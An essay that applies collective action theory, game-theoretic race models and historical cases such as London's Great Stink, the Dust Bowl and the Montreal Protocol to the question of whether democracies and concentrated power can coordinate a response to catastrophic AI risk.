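# Collective action, concentrated power and the capacity of democracies to respond to AI risk

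## What would a coordinated response to AI risk require?

Collective action is joint effort by a group, such as voters, companies or states, towards something all its members want. Groups often fail at it. A fishing fleet can overfish the waters it depends on, and a city's air can stay dirty long after most residents would pay for clean air. Economists and political scientists have studied such failures since the 1960s. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn on that work because most proposals for making AI safer require many parties to act together.

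One pessimistic argument about AI combines this research with a worry about who holds power. It has four steps:

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. The main remedies on offer, such as mandatory testing of new models, a slower pace of development or an agreement between states, work only if many parties act together.
3. Action of that kind is hard, because each party has reason to leave the effort to others.
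4. Concentrated wealth and political power, along with weakened democratic institutions, make it harder still.

If all four hold, a society could fail to prevent a disaster that nearly all its members would pay to avoid. But someone could accept the first three and think the opposite of the fourth is true, since a few powerful people can sometimes quickly settle questions that millions of voters cannot.

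Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live on, even comfortably, but with no real say over civilisation's future. They also argue that every link between an initial failure and a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. Evidence that a model is very capable or behaves badly is not enough to show that extinction is likely.

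Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with estimates from people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, which averaged 50.5% before the event. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

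Estimates of the risk vary partly because people define catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to qualify. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An event of that size would fall far short of extinction. Still, the first step of the argument requires only that the risk be worth spending money to reduce, and a 5% chance of extinction or something close to it is enough on almost any view of what human survival is worth.

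Remedies for AI risk differ in how many parties they need. One country can require testing within its own borders. Halting a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, would take "all relevant companies and governments", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers on AI, cites estimates by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much coordination could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt put the risk at about 45% if perhaps ten people in each company work on safety measures, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. These are tentative guesses, and Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction.

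### Who pays for a public good

A public good is a benefit that no one in a group can keep from the others. Clean air is the usual example. Preventing AI from killing everyone is another, because the people who fought against safety rules would survive along with those who fought for them. A free rider is someone who enjoys a public good without contributing to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century description of the difficulty. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

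The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Its central condition is that a member of a group will pay for a public good alone only if that member's share of the group's benefit exceeds the cost. If the good costs c and is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction s of that value pays when s × V > c.

Suppose a safety measure costs 10,000 and is worth 1,000,000 to a group, a hundred times its cost. A member with a 0.1% share of the benefit gains only 1,000, so that member would lose 9,000 by paying alone and does not pay. A member with a 5% share gains 50,000, so that member pays the full cost and is still 40,000 ahead. Paying alone is worthwhile only for a member whose share is above 1%. A group of 1,000 equal members therefore goes without the measure, although each could have received a benefit of 1,000 for a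 contribution of 10. If one member of the group had a 5% share, that member would pay for the measure and everyone would benefit.

So concentration can help, because the large stakeholder supplies the good while the rest free ride. Olson (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in the dictionary entry *collective action*. Olson gives the example of military alliances, where the members with the most at stake tend to bear more than their proportional share of the burden. A state with a very large stake in avoiding an AI disaster might likewise pay for testing or safety research that protects everyone, without asking anyone for permission or help.

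By the same reasoning, small industries organise while the public mostly does not. If two firms dominate an industry, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does for the industry. In a group of a million equal members, each would get a millionth. Two firms can also bargain, since each sees at once what the other does. Olson observes that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers, and that the same is true of taxpayers and the poor. Large groups that do hold together usually rely on what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties for individual members, as when a trade union makes membership a condition of getting a job. Established and better-off groups have more of these incentives available.

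Political scientists speak of concentrated benefits and scattered costs: when a policy enriches a few firms and costs everyone else a little, the firms lobby and most other people don't. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count doesn't measure influence over decisions, but the proportions are what Olson's theory predicts.

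The worked example also changes if the measure would cost the 5% member 60,000 in profits. That member still gains 50,000 from greater safety, but it is 10,000 worse off on balance and would spend up to that amount to stop the measure. No member with a 0.1% share would spend more than 1,000 to save it. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models of their time, may well be in this position, because they share in any disaster but also own a large part of the gains from pressing ahead. Whether concentration helps or harms therefore depends on whether the large stakeholder would gain or lose on balance, which Olson's condition does not determine.

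In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) dispute a different part of the theory, the idea that large groups are bound to do worse. Olson's result holds when a good costs more as more people share it, but much of politics does not work like that. Campaigning for a law costs about the same whether the law protects a thousand people or a million, and each person's safety is worth no less because others are safe too. A bigger group is then more likely to include someone willing and able to pay. If one person in a hundred fits that description, a group of ten has roughly a 10% chance of including one, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

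Inequality helps here too. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users who want to buy a shared program for $125 and are willing to give $5 on average. If they are all willing to give the same amount, it takes 25 of them. If the amounts vary around the same average, the 20 most generous members of a group of 100 can cover the cost, and in a group of 10,000 it takes only 16. But they add that when a good costs more than anyone in the group can or will pay, the group's size makes no difference to the outcome. A rich donor can fund a campaign for AI testing, but this limit applies to a treaty between rival states, which nobody can buy.

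### Enforcement or trust

Holding back is a different sort of contribution from paying a bill, because its value depends on what rivals do. Game theorists describe such situations with payoff tables. In this example, A and B are AI developers, which could be companies or states. Each can either race or hold back by testing thoroughly and moving slowly. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

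In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't solve this, because A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back. They need enforcement, such as an authority that takes 2 points from any developer that races. Racing then yields 2 if the rival holds back and −1 if the rival races, while holding back still yields 3 and 0, so holding back is better in both cases.

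Thomas Hobbes justified the state along these lines in 1651. Rival states have no such authority above them, but repeated dealings can partly substitute for one, because a party that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a game in which cooperation is easier. This helps little if a single round of the AI race could be decisive, since there might be no later round in which to retaliate.

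The easier game is the assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or trust dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the 3s and 4s have changed places. Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races. Both outcomes are stable, so two parties who would each rather hold back can end up racing out of fear. To avoid this, they need trust or, failing that, some way to check on each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 1 + 2p, so A holds back once p is above one half. Raising the payoff from joint restraint from 4 to 10 lowers that threshold to one eighth.

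Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. They say the winner would risk war with its rivals, loss of control over its own system, and a concentration of power at home that could end its democracy. Because each side has so much to lose, even imperfect inspection could give both enough confidence to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more conditional answer in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model of two states, a race is the only stable outcome when leaders consider the harm from losing control small compared with the benefit of winning. As leaders come to see that harm as greater, the situation can turn into an assurance game, and if they consider it great enough, each side stops for its own sake. In another case, the leading state would pause but the trailing one would race to overtake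 it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual halt is limited at present.

The main question is whether a state would want to race if its rival held back. Nobody can measure the payoffs, and both papers assume that governments are rational. Leaders who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma will race even if they are wrong.

### What elections, parties and law add

Within a country, people have ways around Olson's condition. If the 1,000 equal members in the earlier example, who went without their safety measure, could vote on a compulsory levy of 10 each, every member would be 990 better off with the levy, so it would pass. Nobody could free ride because the levy would bind everyone, and no large stakeholder would be needed. An election works similarly on a national scale, combining millions of stakes that are each too small to act on into one decision that binds the whole group.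 Some free riding remains, because one vote almost never decides the result and a voter therefore has little selfish reason to study AI policy before voting. But voting is a much smaller burden than buying the measure alone.

Political parties sustain the effort between elections. They combine scattered demands into a programme. Because a party keeps its name, voters can punish it years later, which gives its politicians some reason to provide benefits too thinly spread for any lobby to pursue. Law can solve both of the games above. Penalties change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, and in an assurance game a public rule lets each company know that its rivals must hold back too. A company willing to spend six months on testing if its competitors did the same can then do so without falling behind.

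This is why the fourth step of the argument brings in democracy. If wealthy interests can steer elections, or leaders can ignore courts, a scattered public loses its easiest way to act together and can only hope that some large stakeholder shares its interests. Enforcement alone does not require democracy, however, and Hobbes thought an absolute monarch would do it best. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes the opposite view on existential risk. He told TIME that a dictator surrounded by yes-men will make wrong decisions because nobody honestly says what can go wrong. The mechanism is plausible, but his one example is Vladimir Putin, and a single ruler's mistakes cannot show that democracies do better. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio also lists concentration of power among the catastrophic risks that AI creates, so concentrated power may be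 part of the harm as well as an obstacle to preventing it.

### Three ways to fail

When a society does nothing about a danger, the inaction alone does not show why. Its people may not want action, they may want it but be unable to coordinate, or they may coordinate but be overruled by someone more powerful.

The evidence on whether people want action on AI is mixed. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But agreeing with a pollster takes no commitment, and AI ranks low when people name the issues that matter most to them. Organised groups seem little different. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that, of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". This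 is a crude measure, since a submission can describe a danger in other terms. Where people lack the will to act, the remedy is persuasion, or perhaps just time. Google's chief executive has argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents that remark as alarming. It describes politicians who assume that the companies have AI under control, and people in the companies who assume that regulation will fix the problem. If that is right, some of those who want the danger dealt with are failing to act together because each expects somebody else to deal with it. Persuading them that the danger is real would not be enough. They would also need to organise, and then they would need enforcement or trust, depending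 on which game they are in.

A majority can also organise behind a bill and be overruled, either because a president vetoes it or because an industry that stands to lose from it gets it killed in committee. This is a conflict rather than a collective action problem in the strict sense, because the bill was stopped by an opponent who does not share the majority's interest, and not by free riding. The charge against concentrated power is most direct in these cases. Proving it requires evidence that an organised group made a definite demand and that somebody's wealth or office helps to explain the decision against it. A poll showing that the public wanted a different outcome is not enough.

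The three can be hard to separate in practice. A company with a large advertising budget may keep people from wanting a rule, and people who expect to lose may never organise, so outsiders may mistake their silence for indifference.

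## Do the powerful act only when a danger reaches them?

Rich and powerful people can often escape a danger that others have to live with. They can move out of a polluted district, buy clean water or hire guards. A common cynical view is that they will pay to remove a danger for everyone only once they can no longer escape it. If so, a society's response to a danger depends less on how many people it harms than on whether the rich and powerful are among them.

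In *Zorg en de staat* (1989), the Dutch edition of *In Care of the State* (1988), the sociologist Abram de Swaan turned a version of this idea into a theory. He wanted to explain why Western countries built compulsory national systems of health care, schooling and poor relief, although sickness, ignorance and poverty happen to individuals. His explanation relies on external effects, the costs or benefits that people's conduct or situation imposes on others who did not choose them. A poor family's illness could infect its richer neighbours, and hunger could lead to theft or riots. The poor were also useful to the rich as workers, soldiers, customers and political supporters.

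No rich household could deal with these effects alone, so the rich had a collective action problem of their own. On this theory, they pay for a common remedy when the hardships of the poor affect them, they cannot escape privately, and they find a way to get each other to contribute. This requires more than the cynical view does, because a danger can reach every rich household in a city and still go unaddressed if each waits for the others.

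De Swaan uses medieval charity to show how people got past this problem. A farmer who gave nothing risked the anger of wandering beggars, but one who gave generously while the neighbours did not was soon overrun. Priests told each farmer, often wrongly, that the neighbours were giving just as much. If enough farmers believed this and gave, it became true. This was close to an assurance game. It worked only while people trusted each other, and a war or a famine could undo it.

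### Moving away from cholera

De Swaan's best-known illustration is cholera, a disease that spreads mainly through water contaminated with sewage and can kill a healthy person within hours. According to de Swaan, the epidemic of 1832 killed 18,000 people in England and as many in Paris alone. Well-off townspeople blamed the slums but did not feel safe from them. In each epidemic, many people fled. The authorities cleaned out the filthiest lodging houses and hosed down the streets, but stopped when the danger passed, after 1832 and again after 1849. De Swaan concludes that even the panic of those years was not enough to bring about the reforms.

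Those who could afford it moved permanently to cleaner districts, a strategy de Swaan calls individual isolationism. They escaped the daily smell and dirt, but epidemics could still spread to them from the slums. They also had less reason to pay for a citywide remedy, since they could buy bottled water or have a private company pipe water in and take their waste away.

But their exit unintentionally created an easy market for water pipes and sewers. Households in a new district were similar and could all pay, and whoever ran the network could leave out anyone who did not subscribe. Builders used flush toilets as a selling point, and these needed both a water supply and a drain. In older and more mixed districts, where the landlord usually had to pay, English landlords organised against the pipes and became known as the "dirty party". Poor districts were connected last. By then the main pipes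 ran under most of the city and extending them cost relatively little, so councils made connection compulsory, often at public expense. De Swaan argues that sanitation became a true public good only at that point.

The arguments for all this building came from fear of epidemics, but in de Swaan's account private demand for comfort did more to determine when it happened. His theory therefore fits poorly with the claim that the rich built sewers because they were afraid of cholera. Exit weakened support for a common remedy, but the people who left also paid for the first part of a network that everyone else later joined. A remedy can spread this way only if it can begin as a private service.

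### London before the Great Stink

London is a good place to test the theory because Parliament sat beside the river into which the city's sewers emptied. *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London* (Halliday, 1997) lists 6,536 recorded cholera deaths in the capital in the epidemic of 1832, 14,137 in 1849 and 10,738 in 1854. These epidemics killed more than 31,000 people before the summer when the money for new sewers finally came.

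The rich were less likely than the poor to die of cholera, but they were still at risk. The City of London's medical officer later averaged the death rates from the epidemics of 1849, 1854 and 1866, in a report now in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* collection. On average, cholera killed 21 in every 10,000 people in wealthy St George's, Hanover Square, and 57 in every 10,000 in Bethnal Green, a poor district in the East End.

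Parliament did not ignore the deaths. A General Board of Health began work in 1848, and an 1852 law required water companies to stop drawing water from the dirtiest stretch of the Thames. In 1855 Parliament created the Metropolitan Board of Works and gave it the duty of keeping London's sewage out of the river in or near the city. Halliday argues that fear of cholera contributed to the Board's creation.

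Some of the reforms made the Thames dirtier. Lord Derby, the prime minister, told the House of Lords in 1858 that recent sanitary rules had cleaned London's houses and sewers by pouring all their filth into the river, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Flush toilets added to the problem by letting wealthy families send their waste straight to the river, according to the London Museum's *A very smelly summer in the city*. The waste these families had removed from their own homes ended up in the water beside Parliament.

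By the spring of 1856 the Board's engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, had a plan. Large sewers would catch the waste before it reached the river and carry it east of the city. Little of this was new, and Bazalgette had already examined 137 schemes that others had submitted in 1850. According to Halliday, the plan then stalled for two years over where the sewers should end, who had the authority to decide, and who should pay:

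- **July 1856.** Sir Benjamin Hall, the minister whose approval the Board needed, sent the plan back because the sewage would enter the river inside London's boundary, which the 1855 law forbade.
- **November 1856.** Hall rejected a second version because the tide would still carry sewage back into London.
- **July 1857.** Three engineers appointed by Hall recommended discharging the waste much further downstream. They put the cost at £5.4 million, while the Board's own estimates did not exceed about £2.4 million.
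- **November 1857.** Hall said that Parliament would refuse to pay towards the extra distance. The Board replied that it could not lawfully charge London's ratepayers for it.
- **June 1858.** The Board voted on 2 June to put off any further consideration until October.

Then the weather turned hot, and on 16 June the temperature reached 94.5°F (about 35°C) in the shade, according to the historian Rosemary Ashton in Michigan Public's *London Literally Stank In The Summer Of 1858* (2017). Members of Parliament could not bear to sit in the library or the committee rooms on the river side. One of them asked what the government would do to protect the health of members of both Houses. The official in charge of the building's ventilation wrote that he could no longer be responsible for the health of the House.

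The Board stopped delaying and approved Bazalgette's scheme on 29 June. Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), introduced a bill on 15 July, and it became law 18 days later, on 2 August.

Disraeli's speech in Hansard sets out the terms. The Board could borrow £3 million and repay it from a special London property tax of threepence in the pound, which would raise about £140,000 a year for forty years. The Treasury guaranteed the loans so that lenders would charge less interest, but the country as a whole paid nothing towards the work. The minister lost his veto, and the new law required the Board to keep sewage out of the river within London only "as far as may be practicable", which left the Board free to choose where the sewers ended.

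A less famous clause of the new law dealt with free riders. Under the 1855 law, ratepayers could appeal against their share of the bill on the ground that they benefited less than others from the works. The new clause removed that ground by treating every part of London as benefiting equally. Because the tax was compulsory, richer Londoners did not have to trust each other to contribute.

### Was it the smell?

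In the popular version of this story, a bad smell moved Parliament to act after tens of thousands of deaths had failed to. Some evidence supports this. *The Times* wrote on 18 June that Parliament had been "all but compelled to legislate" by the stench, and the paper was very glad of it. Viscount Ebrington, an MP with experience of London's earlier sewer commissions, said that panic had forced the bill on the government. Halliday also concludes that the weather ended a dispute that the engineers had failed to settle on its merits.

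But the deaths had already helped to produce a responsible board, and the board had produced a plan. In the summer of 1858, the stench gave Parliament a reason to stop insisting on the right answer about the outfalls and settle for a plan that many legislators thought imperfect. According to Hansard, the Duke of Newcastle told the Lords that it was better to proceed at once "even at the risk of making a false step".

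The powerful had smelled the river before. In the summer of 1857 the Lord Chamberlain, a senior officer of the royal household, complained to Hall that the air had driven him off the terrace at Parliament and that he often had to shut his office door, but no new sewer law followed. The heat was worse in 1858, but Hall's government had also fallen that February, and Bazalgette later credited the new minister, Lord John Manners, with leaving the Board free to build. Parliament also had a deadline, because its session ended on 2 August and the next began in February, according to Habitats & Heritage's *The Great Stink*. One summer in one city is too little evidence to separate these causes.

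The popular version is also wrong about the smell. Most doctors of the time accepted the miasma theory, which held that foul air from rotting matter caused disease. People who believed this thought the stench itself could kill them. Disraeli told the Commons that there was "a pervading apprehension of pestilence" in London. *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health*, a nineteenth-century medical article, describes how people of all classes had loudly predicted cholera and fever.

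They were mistaken. London's death rate in 1858 was 2.36 per hundred people, slightly below its average of 2.43 for the decade, according to figures in Halliday. *Do Bad Smells Cause Disease?*, another article of the period, reported that customs officers who worked along the river had fewer bowel complaints than usual that summer. So Parliament acted on a danger that was not reaching its members through the air, and the remedy happened to help against a real one in the water. The theory must therefore be about the danger people believe they are exposed to. Water that looked clean could kill thousands without causing the same alarm at Westminster. Whether the dangers of AI would reach powerful people in a form they notice is a separate question.

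The London case therefore supports the claim that the powerful act faster when a danger reaches them. Once they felt exposed, they acted in weeks on something that had been stuck for two years. But they had passed useful health laws before that, so the case does not support the popular claim that they act only then.

### The East End in 1866

Cholera returned to London in 1866, before the new sewers were finished. Luckin (1977), in *The Final Catastrophe*, counts nearly 4,000 deaths in the East End between the end of July and the beginning of November. The death rate per 10,000 people was 116 in Stepney, 97 in St George-in-the-East and 63 in Bethnal Green, compared with 2 in St George's, Hanover Square. Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, points out that the outbreak struck an area that Bazalgette's sewer system did not yet protect.

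The poor were connected to the sewers last, as in de Swaan's pattern, and the delay contributed to their deaths, but the missing sewers were only part of the cause. Luckin traces the outbreak to the East London Water Company, which had supplied unfiltered water from open reservoirs, although the 1852 law had banned uncovered reservoirs so close to the city. The company's engineer told *The Times* in August that it had not supplied a drop of unfiltered water for years, but by Christmas he had admitted that it sometimes did. The disease reached people in the East End through a water network they were already connected to. Engineering may also explain some of the delay in connecting the sewers, because the low-lying part of the northern system depended on a large pumping station.

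Medical opinion protected the company. The physician John Snow had argued since 1849 that polluted water spread cholera, but most of London's medical officers still did not accept that water was the main cause, and blamed overcrowding, bad air, poor drainage and the habits of the poor. Even the government inspector who found a "distinct infringement" of the 1852 law would not call the water the principal cause of the deaths. Whatever their own interests were, officials who misunderstood the disease could not hold the right people responsible for it.

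### Ideas as well as interests

The Dutch philosopher Gerard de Vries, in *De cholera en het tekort van de sociologie* ("Cholera and the shortcomings of sociology", 1990), uses this kind of evidence to criticize de Swaan. De Swaan had called the epidemics an object lesson in how much the lives of rich and poor affected each other. De Vries asks who learned that lesson. In 1832 many Americans saw cholera as God's punishment for drink and vice. When news reached New York that respectable people were dying in Montreal, some New Yorkers doubted the reporter. People who believe their good habits protect them do not feel exposed, so they have no reason to pay for sewers.

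De Vries also accuses de Swaan of reading history backwards from its outcome. De Swaan's theory predicts that elites under pressure will eventually agree on a collective remedy, but it does not specify when they will or won't. It doesn't explain why water supply became a public service while households were left to buy their own food, or why Hamburg, a city run by merchants and lawyers, did so little about cholera. After an outbreak in 1873, they tried to improve the sewers and purify the water, but the attempt failed for lack of money, political will and agreement. In 1892 cholera hit Hamburg harder than anywhere else in Germany.

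De Swaan (1990), in *Stobben rooien II*, replied that the book had given ideas a central role. Doctors who thought that cholera passed from person to person recommended healthy personal habits and quarantine, which merchants hated. The miasma theory led to public works. It also made the problem manageable, because a city that could not hope to abolish poverty could at least wash away its rotting waste. Glasgow, Boston and Chicago chose the right remedy for the wrong reasons when they began building sewers in the 1850s, decades before Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1884. De Swaan adds that before people act together, they have to realise that they depend on each other, though they often misunderstand how.

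This is a good answer to the charge of ignoring medicine, but it is weaker on when elites fail. De Swaan says that tracing every case in which collective action did not happen would take a school of researchers. That is fair, but it leaves the theory hard to test, because a city that builds sewers counts as one whose elite has overcome its collective action problem, and a city that doesn't, such as Hamburg, counts as one whose elite has not overcome it yet. The account also doesn't give the poor much part in getting the pipes built, though wider voting rights later gave poor people more influence over public health.

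The exchange suggests a useful addition to the theory. To act, the powerful must be exposed to the danger and unable to leave, and they must also believe in a remedy they can afford and know how to carry out. Londoners had such a remedy in 1858, although most of them were wrong about why it would work.

### Dust over Washington

An American case from the 1930s is often told the same way as the Great Stink. Drought and the ploughing up of grassland had turned parts of the southern Great Plains into the Dust Bowl. In March 1935, dust from the Plains darkened the sky over Washington as Congress began hearings on a soil conservation bill. The bill became law on 27 April and set up a permanent Soil Conservation Service.

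It is safer to treat the popular story about Hugh Bennett, a government soil scientist, as a legend that grew up around real events. In the story, Bennett knew that a storm was coming and dragged out his testimony until it arrived, and the senators were convinced when they went to the windows and saw the sky turn dark. The dust, the hearings and the law are well documented, but the evidence for the perfectly timed performance is much weaker. Its best-known source is *Big Hugh*, an admiring biography that Wellington Brink published in 1951, sixteen years after the hearings, and retellings differ on what Bennett said at the decisive moment.

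Even if every detail were true, the dust would be only part of the explanation. Congress had been funding erosion research since 1929, and Bennett had run a temporary Soil Erosion Service since 1933. A huge storm had already carried dust to the east coast in May 1934, almost a year before the law. Plains farmers also had their own senators and representatives, so Congress had reasons to act even without dust in Washington.

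Bennett's programme was already running when the dust reached Washington, and Bazalgette's plan was ready when the Thames began to stink. Neither case shows what legislators do when a danger reaches them before anyone has worked out a remedy.

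## Why were some modern technological dangers curbed early and others late?

London's sewage came from everyone, and hardly anybody made money from leaving it in the Thames. Many twentieth-century dangers came from products that companies sold at a profit or weapons that governments wanted, so somebody powerful stood to lose from a remedy. The dates for the four compared here are approximate, because people can disagree about what counts as a warning or as action.

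| | Early warning | Who bore the harm | Who paid for the remedy | What changed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | Everyone, especially light-skinned people | Chemical makers and their customers | An ozone hole appeared and substitutes were in sight | 13 years, to a treaty |
| Leaded petrol | 1924–25 | Everyone near traffic, especially children | Additive makers, refiners and motorists | New cars needed unleaded fuel | About 50 years in the US, 97 worldwide |
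| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1954 | Everyone, especially children and people near test sites | Armed forces and weapons laboratories | Protest, a near-war and a way to test underground | 9 years |
| Year-2000 computer fault | 1970s | Organisations with old software, and their customers | The same organisations | The date came close | Over 20 years, but mostly before any harm |

### DuPont changes sides

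Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nonflammable, nontoxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine breaks down ozone and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone at that height blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

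Americans reacted quickly, before anyone had found an ozone hole or identified a victim. Consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). But spray cans were easy to give up, and the ban did not cover refrigerators or air conditioners. European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers.

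DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought the restrictions. One of its executives told the Senate that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was "purely speculative", though the company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. DuPont later said it had seen no harm in waiting because it expected any ozone loss to be gradual and the scientific answers to come fairly soon.

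For a few years, delaying new rules on CFCs looked reasonable. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimates of future ozone loss to 2–4% in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration was reluctant to add new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal.

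In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Scientists still disagreed about the cause, but a "hole" alarmed people more than a declining trend had. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that money was a large part of the reason. The spray-can ban had left American producers with spare capacity and poor margins. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them, but there would be a market for them only if governments took the cheaper CFCs away. A DuPont manager later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The company's managers also expected strict American rules anyway, and a treaty would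 at least bind their foreign competitors.

Scientific evidence, as well as profit, probably influenced DuPont. In early March 1988, six months after the treaty, its chairman said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. An international team then reported ozone losses of up to 3% over populated parts of the United States and Europe. Three weeks after the chairman's statement, the company announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs entirely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The market for substitutes can't have changed much in that time, so the new findings probably made the difference. Three senators had also reminded DuPont of its old promise, though company officials denied that this affected them.

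### A bargain for the United States

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halve their CFC use in about a decade. The United States had wanted deeper cuts. Sunstein argues that it pushed so hard because the treaty was a bargain for Americans, and compares it with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. These are estimates of what each treaty would bring the United States alone, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto):

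| | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| US follows Montreal's rules alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| US follows Kyoto's rules alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

By these figures, the United States was a large stakeholder in Olson's sense. Its own benefit from acting alone was about 65 times the cost, so it had reason to act even if every other country free-rode. But acting alone would not have saved the ozone layer. The same analysis projected that half the ozone would be gone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

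The benefits rest on a projection of more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, and their size depends heavily on the weight analysts give to future people. Sunstein doesn't defend the exact numbers. His argument requires only that officials and legislators had roughly this picture in mind, and Senate votes are consistent with that. In 1987, under a Republican president not known for protecting the environment, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge strong action on ozone. Ten years later, under a Democratic president, it voted unanimously against any climate treaty that would harm the economy or exempt developing countries.

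The Montreal Protocol also fits the idea that powerful people respond to dangers that reach them. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, so most of the richest countries had a lot to gain from the treaty. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, wanted people to avoid the danger individually, through "personal protection" such as hats and sunglasses, rather than through a treaty. Hodel disputed the reports, and the idea met with ridicule.

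### How the treaty made joining worthwhile

Poorer countries had less to gain from phasing out CFCs. They used few CFCs but wanted more refrigerators, and could have taken over the production that rich countries gave up. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), argues that good treaty design solved this problem, and that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

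The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Poorer countries got easier limits at first but eventually had to meet the same ones as rich countries. From 1990 rich countries also paid them for the cost of complying, and by July 2007 had contributed $2.27 billion. Members never had to carry out the threat to cut off trade, which was believable because doing so would also stop production from moving to non-members.

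The threat of losing trade with members grows stronger as more countries join. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10, and staying outside costs it 1 in lost trade for every five members. With 20 members, staying out costs only 4, so the country stays out. With 60 members, it costs 12, so the country joins. Countries in this position want to join only when there are more than 50 members. If a fund covers 6 of the 10, that tipping point falls to 20.

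*Earth stewardship* points out that a threat of this kind can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point of this sort in the Montreal Protocol. India, which had planned to expand its CFC industry, resisted at first and joined in 1992, after the treaty's fund had been set up.

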